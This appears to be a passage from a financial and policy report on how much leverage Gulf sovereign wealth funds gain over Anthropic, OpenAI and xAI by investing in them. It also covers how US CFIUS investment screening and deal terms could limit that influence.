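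Labs accept changes of this size without anyone threatening them. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026), which was published in a week when technology stocks were falling. By the same arithmetic, that cut would cost OpenAI's shareholders a little over $3 billion on a $30 billion round.

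The calculation fails if no other investor will fill the round at any reasonable price. The lab could then lose its whole plan, so it matters how soon its cash runs out.

Leverage also depends on how much of the money comes from one place. Saudi Arabia's PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala together promised about $60 billion of SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund, which started in 2017. When SoftBank wanted to put up to $16 billion more into the office company WeWork, the two funds reportedly objected, and SoftBank invested about $2 billion instead. WeWork later filed for bankruptcy, so the objection was good commercial judgment. Gulf state funds will evidently use their leverage when they supply most of the money, but none of them has supplied close to that share of a lab's capital.

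### Anthropic then and now

When Amodei wrote in July 2025 that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Gulf money, Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion and its losses were about to grow quickly. Its operating loss was $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.06 billion for the full year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which puts the second-half loss at about $5.9 billion. At that pace, the $13 billion Anthropic raised in September 2025 would have covered about 13 months of losses, and each billion dollars from Qatar's fund would have covered about one month.

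Anthropic's cash held up much better than its operating losses suggest. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. It had therefore used only $9.4 billion, net, since its founding. thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, so it had probably used about $13 billion by the end of 2025. The nearly $20 billion it had raised before any Gulf fund bought new shares would have covered that.

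Strictly speaking, Anthropic didn't need Gulf money to pay its bills, but Amodei couldn't have known this in 2025. First-half revenue grew fourteenfold over the following year, and planning on such growth would have been reckless. Suppliers also sign long computing contracts only with customers they expect to be able to pay, so a large bank balance is useful even if the company never spends it. An investor described Anthropic's spending to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

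This is a good argument for the September 2025 round, but a weaker one for including Qatar in it. More than a dozen other firms joined. The investment firm Iconiq led the round, and Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, quotes Iconiq's founder, Divesh Makan, as later saying, "I wish we had put even more." He said this after the shares had risen, but it suggests that another investor would readily have replaced Qatar.

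Gulf funds can't have supplied much of the $141.1 billion either. MGX paid at most about $7 billion if its average price was no higher than that of the February 2026 round. Qatar's total is unknown, but if it matched the roughly $4.5 billion that Singapore's GIC invested, MGX and Qatar together would have supplied around $12 billion, or 8 percent. Without that money, Anthropic would still have had about $120 billion in June 2026.

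Turning Gulf funds away would still have cost Anthropic's existing shareholders money. If excluding every Gulf bidder had lowered the valuation in the $65 billion round of May 2026 by 5 percent, they would have given up another 0.3 percent of the company, worth about $3 billion. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, could have afforded that. The stock market listing in November further weakens the case that it needed Gulf money, because investors ordered more than $500 billion worth of shares, nearly seven times the number on offer. Investors often order more shares than they want when they expect bankers to cut their orders, but even if only a quarter of the orders were serious, Anthropic could have sold every share and had buyers left over.

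Gulf money was therefore a useful backup for Anthropic in 2025, but by late 2026 it was one source of capital among many. Amodei's forecast was reasonable when he made it, but later events haven't supported it.

Anthropic could need more capital again. It has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power, and about half of that falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The listing and the private placement raised about $105 billion for the company itself, which brings its cash and short-term investments to roughly $237 billion, before fees and anything it has earned or spent since June. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level and the payments were spread evenly, they would exceed revenue by roughly $40 billion a year, before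 wages and other costs. Anthropic's cash would cover that gap for several years.

The danger is greatest if Anthropic's revenue and share price fall together. Most of its large computing contracts can't be canceled, so it would still have to pay for them. It could sell more shares or borrow, though thezvi notes that its bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. A state fund that can wait ten years for its return might then be the only buyer willing to invest a large sum quickly, and it could ask for more than shares in return.

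Barclays, the British bank, was in that position in 2008, when it raised billions of pounds from Qatari and Abu Dhabi investors to avoid a government rescue. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that Barclays had agreed to pay Qatari entities £322 million under "advisory" agreements without properly disclosing them to its shareholders. Barclays paid a £40 million fine in 2024, although courts had acquitted the former executives charged over the payments. Qatar's leverage got it money but no known change in how the bank was run. The public learned the details only through investigations that lasted years.

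### OpenAI

OpenAI needs outside money more than Anthropic does, because it expects to spend far more than it earns for years. It forecasts a cash shortfall of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to a company presentation described in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). It expects $840 billion of revenue, against $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would run out in 2028, and it would have to find about $156 billion more to get through 2030.

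These forecasts have changed a lot. In May, OpenAI projected that it would use $305 billion over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The yearly figures from February, in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, add up to only $179 billion. A change in OpenAI's own plans can alter its capital needs by more than any Gulf fund is likely to invest.

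MGX supplied little of OpenAI's March round. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Individual investors put in more than $3 billion. That leaves less than $9 billion for MGX and more than a dozen other named firms. MGX therefore supplied under 8 percent of the round, and probably far less, which can't have bought it much more than 1 percent of OpenAI.

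The Emirati press calls MGX a co-lead of the round, but The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* names SoftBank and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as co-leads and lists MGX as a participant. The difference matters little for leverage because three companies provided 90 percent of the money.

OpenAI has also done without a much larger sum. Nvidia signed a letter of intent for up to $100 billion and then invested $30 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), and the March round still closed. A letter of intent isn't binding, and OpenAI hadn't yet received the other $70 billion, but that was at least seven times as much as MGX could have put into the round.

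Gulf investors became more important to OpenAI in the autumn, when Altman postponed its listing to 2027 or later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* relays a Bloomberg report that a new private round could let OpenAI delay its listing by another one or two quarters. The February forecast had OpenAI using $85 billion in 2028. At that rate, another $30 billion would last about four months, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report, so the investors could mostly offer OpenAI more time before it lists.

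The delay may hold up some of Amazon's investment. When the March round closed, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If that condition still applies, OpenAI would run out of cash around the start of 2028 on the February schedule, instead of the middle of that year. But 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says Amazon has already paid in full. If so, OpenAI has less reason to worry about running out of cash sooner.

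The October talks are the closest on record to a Gulf investment with something attached. OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion from a group that the investment firm Coatue would lead alongside investors from the UAE, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026), which drew on CNBC. CNBC's sources said the Emirati investment might come with an agreement for the UAE to provide OpenAI with more computing capacity. OpenAI wants that capacity, so such an agreement wouldn't be evidence that the UAE had demanded anything. But if one government offers both the money and the data centers, OpenAI would lose both by offending it, and the $1.5 billion estimate above would be too low.

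If Emirati funds supplied half of a $30 billion round, their $15 billion would be about a tenth of the money OpenAI still has to raise by 2030, enough to get its executives' attention but not to dictate to them. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on November 6 that the company had raised $11 billion, a little over a third of what it wanted. That could be a first installment, or the round could be smaller than OpenAI had hoped, which would strengthen the position of any investor still deciding.

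### xAI

In early 2026, HUMAIN invested $3 billion of the $20 billion that xAI raised. That 15 percent is the largest known share of any lab's funding round supplied by a single Gulf investor. Bloomberg had reported in mid-2025 that xAI was using up about $1 billion a month, so HUMAIN's money would have lasted about three months at that pace. HUMAIN was also planning a 500-megawatt data center for xAI. For a few weeks, HUMAIN may have had more leverage over a frontier lab than any other Gulf investor has had.

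The merger with SpaceX ended that. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, 25 times what HUMAIN had invested. Anthropic has also agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The stock market isn't an entirely dependable source of money. SpaceX's shares rose from $135 to more than $200 after the listing and fell as low as about $108 before recovering, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*. But at any of those prices, SpaceX could raise $3 billion by selling a tiny stake.

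| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI, now in SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that a Gulf fund can have supplied | About 8 percent of all money raised, for MGX and Qatar together, on generous assumptions | Under 8 percent of the March 2026 round, for MGX | 15 percent of one round, for HUMAIN |
| Cash | About $237 billion after the listing | March's $122 billion, which runs out in 2028 | $75 billion from the June listing, shared with the rest of SpaceX |
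| Known need to 2030 | About $450 billion of commitments, largely payable from revenue | $278 billion more than it expects to earn | No separate forecast |
| Other sources | Stock market, bonds, technology companies | Technology companies, SoftBank, private funds, a listing from 2027 | Stock market, computing sales |
| Gulf leverage from capital | Low, unless the market falls sharply | Moderate, and higher the longer the listing slips | Low, apart from personal ties to Musk |

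### The investor's weak position

A fund that already owns shares in a lab can lose money by refusing to invest more. If a fund held 1 percent of OpenAI, worth $12.5 billion at the latest valuation, and its refusal lowered the share price by 5 percent, it would lose $625 million on paper, while a newcomer would lose nothing. Repeat investors such as MGX know a lab's executives better, but they have more to lose from hurting the lab.

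Investors also can't leave easily. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market, so a large holder who wants to sell has to find a private buyer and, in most start-ups, get the company's permission. MGX's board has discussed returning money to its investors early, which it can do only if the companies it has invested in list or let it sell. So OpenAI has some leverage over MGX too, because it can make selling harder.

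When demand for a lab's shares exceeds supply, the lab can also reward investors by choosing who gets them. Anthropic gave existing backers priority in its listing, and the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, so each $1 billion allocation gained about $170 million. An investor who had annoyed the company might have received fewer shares. In November 2026, Anthropic had more to offer a Gulf fund than it stood to gain from one.

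War could limit how much the Gulf can invest. Gulf governments earn much of their money by shipping oil and gas through waters that Iran can threaten, and a long conflict would also force them to spend more on defense and repairs at home. So far, the supply of Gulf capital has held up. A June 2026 Fortune headline said that the Iran conflict had not reduced the Gulf's appetite for global investments and that "the opposite is true", and MGX closed its $49 billion fund that summer.

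A shortage of Gulf money would reduce the funds' leverage, because they cannot threaten to withhold money they do not have. The shortage would still hurt a lab that had planned on the money. War can also make private capital more valuable by unsettling stock markets. When OpenAI closed its March round, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, presented the money as a source of flexibility while the Iran war was making public markets uncertain.

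### How state funds have behaved as owners

Economists have studied sovereign wealth funds mostly through the share prices of the listed companies the funds buy into. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, examined 227 purchases and 47 sales. Share prices, adjusted for the market, rose about 1.5 percent in the days around a purchase and fell about 1.4 percent around a sale. They also found that slightly more than half of the companies went through at least one event that pointed to monitoring or influence by the fund, which suggests that state funds are not always passive investors.

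Kotter and Lel's *Friends or foes?* (2011) came closer to the defenders' view. Across roughly 400 investments, share prices rose by about 2 percent when the investment was announced, but the companies' performance and governance didn't change much afterward. Kotter and Lel concluded that the funds behave like passive institutional investors. They also found that the funds tended to pick large, poorly performing companies in financial difficulty, which describes Barclays in 2008 much better than Anthropic in 2026.

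*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, is the most useful of the three for judging the labs because it compares state funds with private investors. It covers about 1,000 purchases between 1980 and 2012. Share prices again rose, by about 1 percent, but by less than when private financial investors made similar purchases. Over the next three years, the companies also had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth than the comparison group. The price discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson interpret the discount as a cost of political influence.

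By this evidence, the labs look safe on board seats and stake size, since the funds have small stakes and no known directors. They look less safe on strict government control, because a serving national security adviser chairs MGX and Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs the parent of HUMAIN. The studies pool Gulf funds with those of countries as different as Singapore and China, so they can't show how Abu Dhabi in particular behaves.

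A bigger problem is that share prices reflect expected profit, and a favor to a government can be profitable. If a lab gave an investor's security service early access to a model in return for a large contract, its share price might rise. Shareholders would also have to know about the favor to react to it. The studies are decent evidence that state funds don't usually ruin companies, but weak evidence about censorship, surveillance or secrets.

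### Uber and the murder of Jamal Khashoggi

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) invested $3.5 billion in Uber in June 2016, at a valuation of $62.5 billion. The fund got a little over 5 percent of the company and a board seat for its head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan. Uber was losing a lot of money competing for market share in several countries, and single investments of that size were rare. The deal shows that a private technology company that needs capital may give a Gulf state a board seat.

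Two years later, Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist and critic of the crown prince, in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, withdrew from an investment conference in Riyadh, saying he was troubled by the reports. Al-Rumayyan kept his seat on the board. In a television interview in 2019, Khosrowshahi called the killing a mistake and compared it with a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. After an outcry, he said he didn't believe his own remarks.

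The executive publicly kept his distance from Saudi Arabia at the height of the scandal, but a year later, with PIF's head on his board, he was making excuses for the murder. Nobody has shown that PIF asked him to play it down. Critics fear this sort of statement from a lab, and this one became known only because he made it on camera.

Other companies acted differently when they had alternatives. Richard Branson suspended talks about a $1 billion Saudi investment in Virgin's space businesses. The entertainment company Endeavor returned $400 million that PIF had already invested. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suspended his role on the advisory board of Neom, the Saudi project to build a new city. SoftBank condemned the killing but kept the Saudi money on which its Vision Fund depended.

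These cases fit the bargaining account fairly well. The companies that could do without Saudi money broke off ties, at least for a while, and the one that relied on it most didn't. Most of the breaks were temporary, and by 2025 Altman and Musk were traveling with President Trump on his tour of the Gulf. A lab's promise to drop an investor after an atrocity is therefore most believable when the lab has plenty of cash, as Anthropic does now, and less believable for OpenAI in 2028 if it still hasn't gone public.

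In two other cases, Saudi Arabia got what it wanted from technology companies without using shares. Netflix removed a comedy show's episode about Khashoggi's killing from its Saudi service after a legal demand from the authorities there. Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding was one of Twitter's largest shareholders, but Saudi Arabia obtained information about its critics from Twitter by recruiting employees, one of whom an American jury convicted in 2022. A lab with no Gulf investors would still face the risks of legal demands and recruited employees once it had customers or staff in the region.

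### Has a lab changed anything for a Gulf investor?

Neither coverage of the labs' funding rounds nor Anthropic's prospectus describes a lab changing a usage policy, public statement or product because a Gulf investor asked. OpenAI's November agreements with Abu Dhabi came during fundraising talks, but they look like ordinary sales.

The one documented policy change concerns Gulf money itself. Anthropic dropped its rule against raising money in the region because of how much the region had to invest. This counts as leverage, even though no government is known to have asked for the change and Qatar's fund did not yet own any shares. Anthropic later turned out not to need the money, so expecting to need it was enough to change the policy.

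The best evidence that Anthropic can refuse a powerful party is its dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction. According to WKNO, Amodei would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic accepted that penalty from its own government, so it could probably refuse MGX too. But the surveillance limit protected Americans, and a request from Abu Dhabi would more likely concern Emiratis.

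The lack of known cases is more reassuring for concessions that would be likely to come out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab has made a concession. If it were a data center, the public would hear about it perhaps four times in five, so hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 17 percent. If it were a paragraph that an employee removed from a draft, it might come out one time in ten, so hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 47 percent. Employees can censor themselves without being asked, so there may be no email to leak and no contract for a regulator to find.

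Researchers could look for investor influence indirectly by counting how often each lab's reports on the misuse of AI mention the UAE, before and after MGX invested, and comparing that with mentions of a similar government that owns no shares, such as Egypt's. The labs publish few such reports and name few governments in them, so even if they never mentioned the UAE, that might be chance.

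## What US investment screening and deal terms can prevent

American investment law deals mostly with formal rights, though an investor can influence a lab without them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can negotiate conditions with the parties, or recommend that the president block a deal or undo one that has closed. But a fund that buys 1 percent of a lab and receives only the shares will usually fall outside CFIUS's authority, so protection against that fund has to come mainly from the terms the lab sets for the deal.

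### When CFIUS can review a small stake

CFIUS could once review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law extended its powers to some investments that don't give control, and the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put the change into effect. CFIUS can now review a minority stake in a lab if it gives the investor control or certain other rights.

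Section 800.208 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as mergers, budgets, major contracts or the dismissal of senior managers, even if the investor never uses that power. The size of the stake matters less than the rights attached to it. In one example from eCFR's *Control*, the government's online text of the rule, a foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes controls a company if it can also end significant contracts. In another, an investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control. A pro rata right alone is not control.

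CFIUS also considers whether several investors belong to the same government, so it could look at MGX and Mubadala together. That would make it harder for Abu Dhabi to split a controlling stake between funds. But their combined stake in Anthropic is too small to give them control without extra rights.

Section 800.211 covers smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data about Americans. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, CFIUS may review a foreign investment in such a company if it gives the investor any of the following:

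- access to important non-public technical information;
- a board seat, a board observer, or the right to nominate either;
- a part in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data, other than by voting shares.

US investment screening has no minimum stake. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, which reproduces this part of the regulations, gives the example of a 4 percent investment that is reviewable because the investor may send an observer to board meetings.

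The frontier labs probably count as sensitive businesses, because the data rules generally apply to companies with health, financial or similar details on more than a million people, and a popular chatbot collects many such details. A lab's models are less certain to count as "critical technology", which mostly means technology that needs an export license. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

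The definition of technical information is also narrow, covering what someone would need to design or produce a critical technology. An earlier version of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Material nonpublic technical information*, explicitly excluded information about a company's financial performance. Under the current rule, a company may tell an investor that it has finished a prototype if it leaves out the technical details, according to an example in FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information*.

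A lab could therefore tell a state fund, without bringing the investment under review, that it had finished training a new model and planned to release it in March. Test results showing that the model can break into computer networks might also fall outside the definition, since nobody needs them to build the model, but a security service would find both kinds of information useful.

### When a fund has to file

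Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. A buyer files to get "safe harbor", which generally protects an approved deal from being reopened. If the parties don't file, CFIUS can review the deal at any time, even years later, according to Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program*.

eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* describes two situations in which the parties must file, normally 30 days before the deal closes. One is when a foreign government's investment company buys a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets this at 25 percent or more of the votes, bought by an investor in which the government has at least 49 percent. At Anthropic, where the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the general votes, a fund would need about half of all the Class A shares to reach 25 percent. They would have cost about $367 billion at the first day's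 closing price.

The other filing requirement has no minimum stake. Parties must file if the company makes a critical technology that would need a license for export to the investor's country, and the investor gets control or one of the rights listed above. This could apply to a Gulf fund with 0.5 percent of a lab and a board observer, but only if the lab's technology needs a license for that country. Exemptions for investors from a few close allies, including Britain and Canada, don't cover any Gulf state.

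### Why a passive stake can escape review

Under section 800.302, a foreign investor can hold up to 10 percent of a company's votes, whatever the stake costs, without CFIUS treating the purchase as a change of control, if it is solely a passive investment. FindLaw's *Solely for the purpose of passive investment* says the investor must not intend to exercise control, must not receive any of the rights listed above, and must not have or develop any purpose other than passive investment. If regulators included the founders' special share in the total, a fund could buy about $147 billion of Anthropic stock and stay within the 10 percent limit.

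HUMAIN didn't need this exemption because its stake in xAI was too small to give it control without extra rights. Otherwise, it might have failed the condition about purpose, since its chief executive rejects passive investments. The separate test for smaller investments depends on the rights the investor receives, not on its motives. A government could buy 1 percent of a lab openly hoping to win a data center, and CFIUS would have no authority over the purchase if the shares came with none of the listed rights.

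The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) would usually have no authority over a data center contract. Its regulations give examples in which a foreign company agrees to buy a manufacturer's entire annual output, or licenses its technology, without gaining control of it. Under those regulations, a branch located entirely abroad is also not a US business. Export controls are the main US check on a project such as Stargate UAE.

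State funds can also invest through another investor's fund. In an example in eCFR, a foreign investor joins a fund's advisory board but can't direct the fund and gets no technical information about the company the fund buys into, so its indirect stake isn't reviewable. This would let a Gulf government own part of a lab through an American venture fund without review, although the case is less clear when the government also controls the fund's manager. Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of a majority of Alpha Wave could make that firm a foreign investor under the rules.

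CFIUS can gain authority to review a new investment if the investor's rights change. A fund could buy shares in five rounds without giving CFIUS authority over any of them, but if it gained a board observer in the sixth, CFIUS could review that deal.

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is public, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the committee must keep filings confidential. *Pentagon Asked to Probe SpaceX for Potential Chinese Ownership* (Reuters, via Newsmax, 2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Defense Department to look into allegations that Chinese investors had hidden SpaceX purchases behind companies in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and whether CFIUS should review them. The department has separate rules on foreign influence over contractors that do classified work. The senators' request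 wasn't about Gulf investors, but it suggests that a lab's parent company, as SpaceX is for xAI, may not know who all its owners are.

### Rain AI and Cerebras

Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in 2022 for Rain AI, a California AI chip start-up in which Sam Altman had also invested. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. An American venture firm, Grep VC, bought them. The case shows that CFIUS can undo a small deal after the money has changed hands. It doesn't show that CFIUS would act against a purely passive stake, because the rights Prosperity7 held aren't public.

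*Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026) lists this forced sale among the funds' complaints about CFIUS, along with long waits and unexplained decisions.

Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, agreed to sell $335 million of its shares to G42, and the two companies notified CFIUS. They then changed the deal so that G42 would get non-voting shares. CFIUS was still reviewing the deal when Cerebras applied to list on the stock market in September 2024, and the review helped delay the listing. In March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale.

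G42 had much more power over Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder. It supplied 87 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2024, so losing its orders would have hurt Cerebras far more than losing a shareholder vote. Making G42's shares non-voting did not reduce its power as a customer. CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the non-voting shares mattered to the approval, which also came under a new administration that wanted more Gulf investment.

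### The fast track for known investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 ordered a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy specifically included sovereign wealth funds and investments in advanced technology, and required the investors to avoid partnering with America's adversaries. The Treasury announced a pilot that May and called the resulting scheme the Known Investor Program.

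The pilot was still running in September 2026, and the Treasury expected the full program to start early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, said it would let CFIUS do "super deep due diligence" on frequent investors in advance, so it could concentrate on the terms of each new deal. The legal timetable would stay the same. Participants' names are confidential, so it isn't public whether MGX, QIA or PIF is one of them.

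The draft criteria don't formally limit the program to particular countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) explains that an investor would need to have filed at least three deals in the previous three years and to expect another within a year. Various ties to China or other adversaries would disqualify it. Applicants would also have to give information about their funds' outside investors and frequent partners. If MGX applied, the Treasury could learn who put money into its $49 billion fund, but the public still wouldn't.

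Membership in the program wouldn't guarantee approval or remove any duty to file. It would also do little for a passive stake in a lab, which needs no approval. The program would matter more for purchases of whole companies, such as Aligned Data Centers, where Gulf buyers have to wait for CFIUS.

### The Trump family's crypto company

The officials who run this screening answer to the president, and Emirati investors have financial ties to his family. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Emirati interests had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million days before Trump's second term began. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Senate Democrats seek probe of reported UAE stake*, attributes the purchase to Sheikh Tahnoon in one place and to G42 in another.

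MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of CNBC's reporting. World Liberty backs each coin with dollars, short-term government debt or similar assets, which earn interest. At a 4 percent return, the assets backing $2 billion of coins would earn about $80 million a year before costs while the coins stayed in circulation.

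The Trump administration approved sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE a few months after the reported 49 percent purchase. In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased export controls on the country and said it would "favorably review" license applications involving MGX. Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule.

Trump said he didn't know about the 49 percent deal and that his family handled the business. His aides say he has given up control of his companies and that outside ethics lawyers review them. World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with the chip decisions. Nobody has shown that it did, and the administration had other reasons for favoring the UAE, including its promises to invest in the United States.

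In February 2026, Warren and Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether CFIUS had reviewed the World Liberty purchase. The 49 percent stake exceeded the 25 percent threshold for mandatory filing, but the parties had to file only if World Liberty counted as a sensitive business and the Emirati government held at least 49 percent of the buyer. Shares that Sheikh Tahnoon owned privately might not count toward the government's stake.

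These ties may change little for passive stakes in the labs, which the law already leaves alone. They matter more in decisions left to officials, such as whether to call in a deal that nobody filed, how hard to look for hidden rights, and how to enforce conditions. A lab that relies on a friendly administration also takes a risk, because a later one could call in any reviewable deal that lacks safe harbor.

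### Terms a lab can set for itself

A lab can set its own limits in the contract when it sells shares. No lab has published its contracts with a Gulf fund, so the last column includes only public information.

| Term | What it blocks | What it costs the lab | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | A say through votes | Probably a slightly lower price | Anthropic, for Bankman-Fried and strategic partners; not known for a Gulf fund's new shares |
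| No board observer | Sight of board papers and a chance to argue | Some large investors may refuse | No Gulf observer known at any lab, and no published ban |
| No technical information | Early knowledge of models and methods | Investors find the lab harder to value | Implied by Amodei's "purely financial" condition, but the wording is unknown |
| Cap per country | A large stake built up through several funds | Fewer bidders in each round | No cap known; Anthropic excluded Saudi Arabia in 2024 |
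| No side letters | Private promises to one investor | Loses funds that need special tax or legal terms | None known |
| Separate investment and sales teams | Discounts or lenient treatment in return for investment | Slower deals, and no combined packages | None known |
| Published holdings | Hidden ownership | Loses funds that want secrecy | None in full; Anthropic named QIA without giving its stake |

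A company gives up little money by selling non-voting shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, has listed shares with and without votes, and their prices have usually been close. Anthropic's founders can already outvote everyone else, so taking away a fund's votes would change little there. The fund could also buy ordinary shares on the stock market.

A ban on board observers does more than a ban on directors. Directors have a legal duty to the company, whereas observers usually have only a contractual duty to keep its papers confidential, so a government's observer could be riskier than a director. But a lab's chief executive can tell a large investor what an observer would have heard in the meeting, so an effective ban would also have to cover private briefings.

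The contract should define technical information more broadly than CFIUS does. The definition could cover test results, release dates and security arrangements, and it should apply before the fund invests, because funds ask the most questions while deciding whether to buy. By then, a lab may already have shown them an unreleased model. Even a good definition helps only if someone notices a breach, and information passed on in conversation leaves few traces.

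A cap of 2 percent per country would have worked at Anthropic only if it counted MGX and Mubadala as one investor. MGX is probably below 2 percent on its own, but the two funds together own about 2.1 percent if Mubadala kept the Anthropic shares it bought from FTX. Anthropic would also have to decide how to count funds that are partly Emirati. Its 2024 exclusion of Saudi Arabia was simpler to apply. Anthropic was considering several other sovereign funds for the FTX shares at the time, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, a Reuters summary of CNBC's report.

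State funds often have ordinary reasons for wanting side letters, such as protecting their tax status or legal immunity. A ban on side letters can also fail to cover the real bargain if the parties put it in a separate contract, as Barclays did with its "advisory" agreements in 2008. A lab could instead require its board to approve every contract with an investor's government or sister companies. At OpenAI, that would include the agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42.

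Separate teams help most with routine decisions. An employee deciding whether an Emirati ministry broke the usage rules should not know that MGX is considering investing in the next round. But the separation ends at the lab's chief executive, and on the Abu Dhabi side at Sheikh Tahnoon. Usage decisions would be safer with someone the chief executive can't overrule.

Publishing holdings wouldn't stop any of this, but it would let outsiders compare a fund's stake with the lab's later decisions. The disclosures would need to name the ultimate owners, because Abu Dhabi's stakes are spread across Lunate, IHC's subsidiaries and the state funds.

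The lab can waive any of these terms. A company short of cash could agree to an observer in its next round and never announce it. CFIUS's examples distinguish between lasting and temporary promises. A foreign investor that owns half of a company and promises not to vote for ten years still has control, but one that owns 20 percent and signs an irrevocable agreement to stay passive may not. Labs could also make their terms irrevocable, or give an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to refuse changes.

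A lab might want the government to enforce the terms instead. CFIUS can do that through a mitigation agreement, which sets conditions and penalties for breaking them. But it can impose one only on a deal it has authority to review. A lab that gives a fund no special rights therefore loses the chance of a binding agreement with CFIUS, and if the lab later breaks its own terms, CFIUS has to find out on its own.

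### What a stock market listing changes

Now that Anthropic is listed, it can no longer turn away Saudi buyers, and PIF can buy its shares through a broker. In one of CFIUS's examples, the committee can't review a foreign company's purchase of 7 percent of a sensitive business on the open market as a passive investor. A listed company can still limit foreign ownership if its charter allows it. US airlines do this because federal law limits foreigners to 25 percent of their votes. Anthropic isn't known to have such a limit, and adding one now would be harder than it would have been before the listing.

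Anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares must publicly report the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors who may try to influence the company file the longer Schedule 13D, which asks about their plans, while passive investors can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G. MGX's estimated 2.7 to 3.7 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares is below the 5 percent threshold. If Mubadala kept the Anthropic shares it bought from FTX and they carry votes, the two funds together would own at least 4.9 percent. A small further purchase could then require a report if the funds act as a group.

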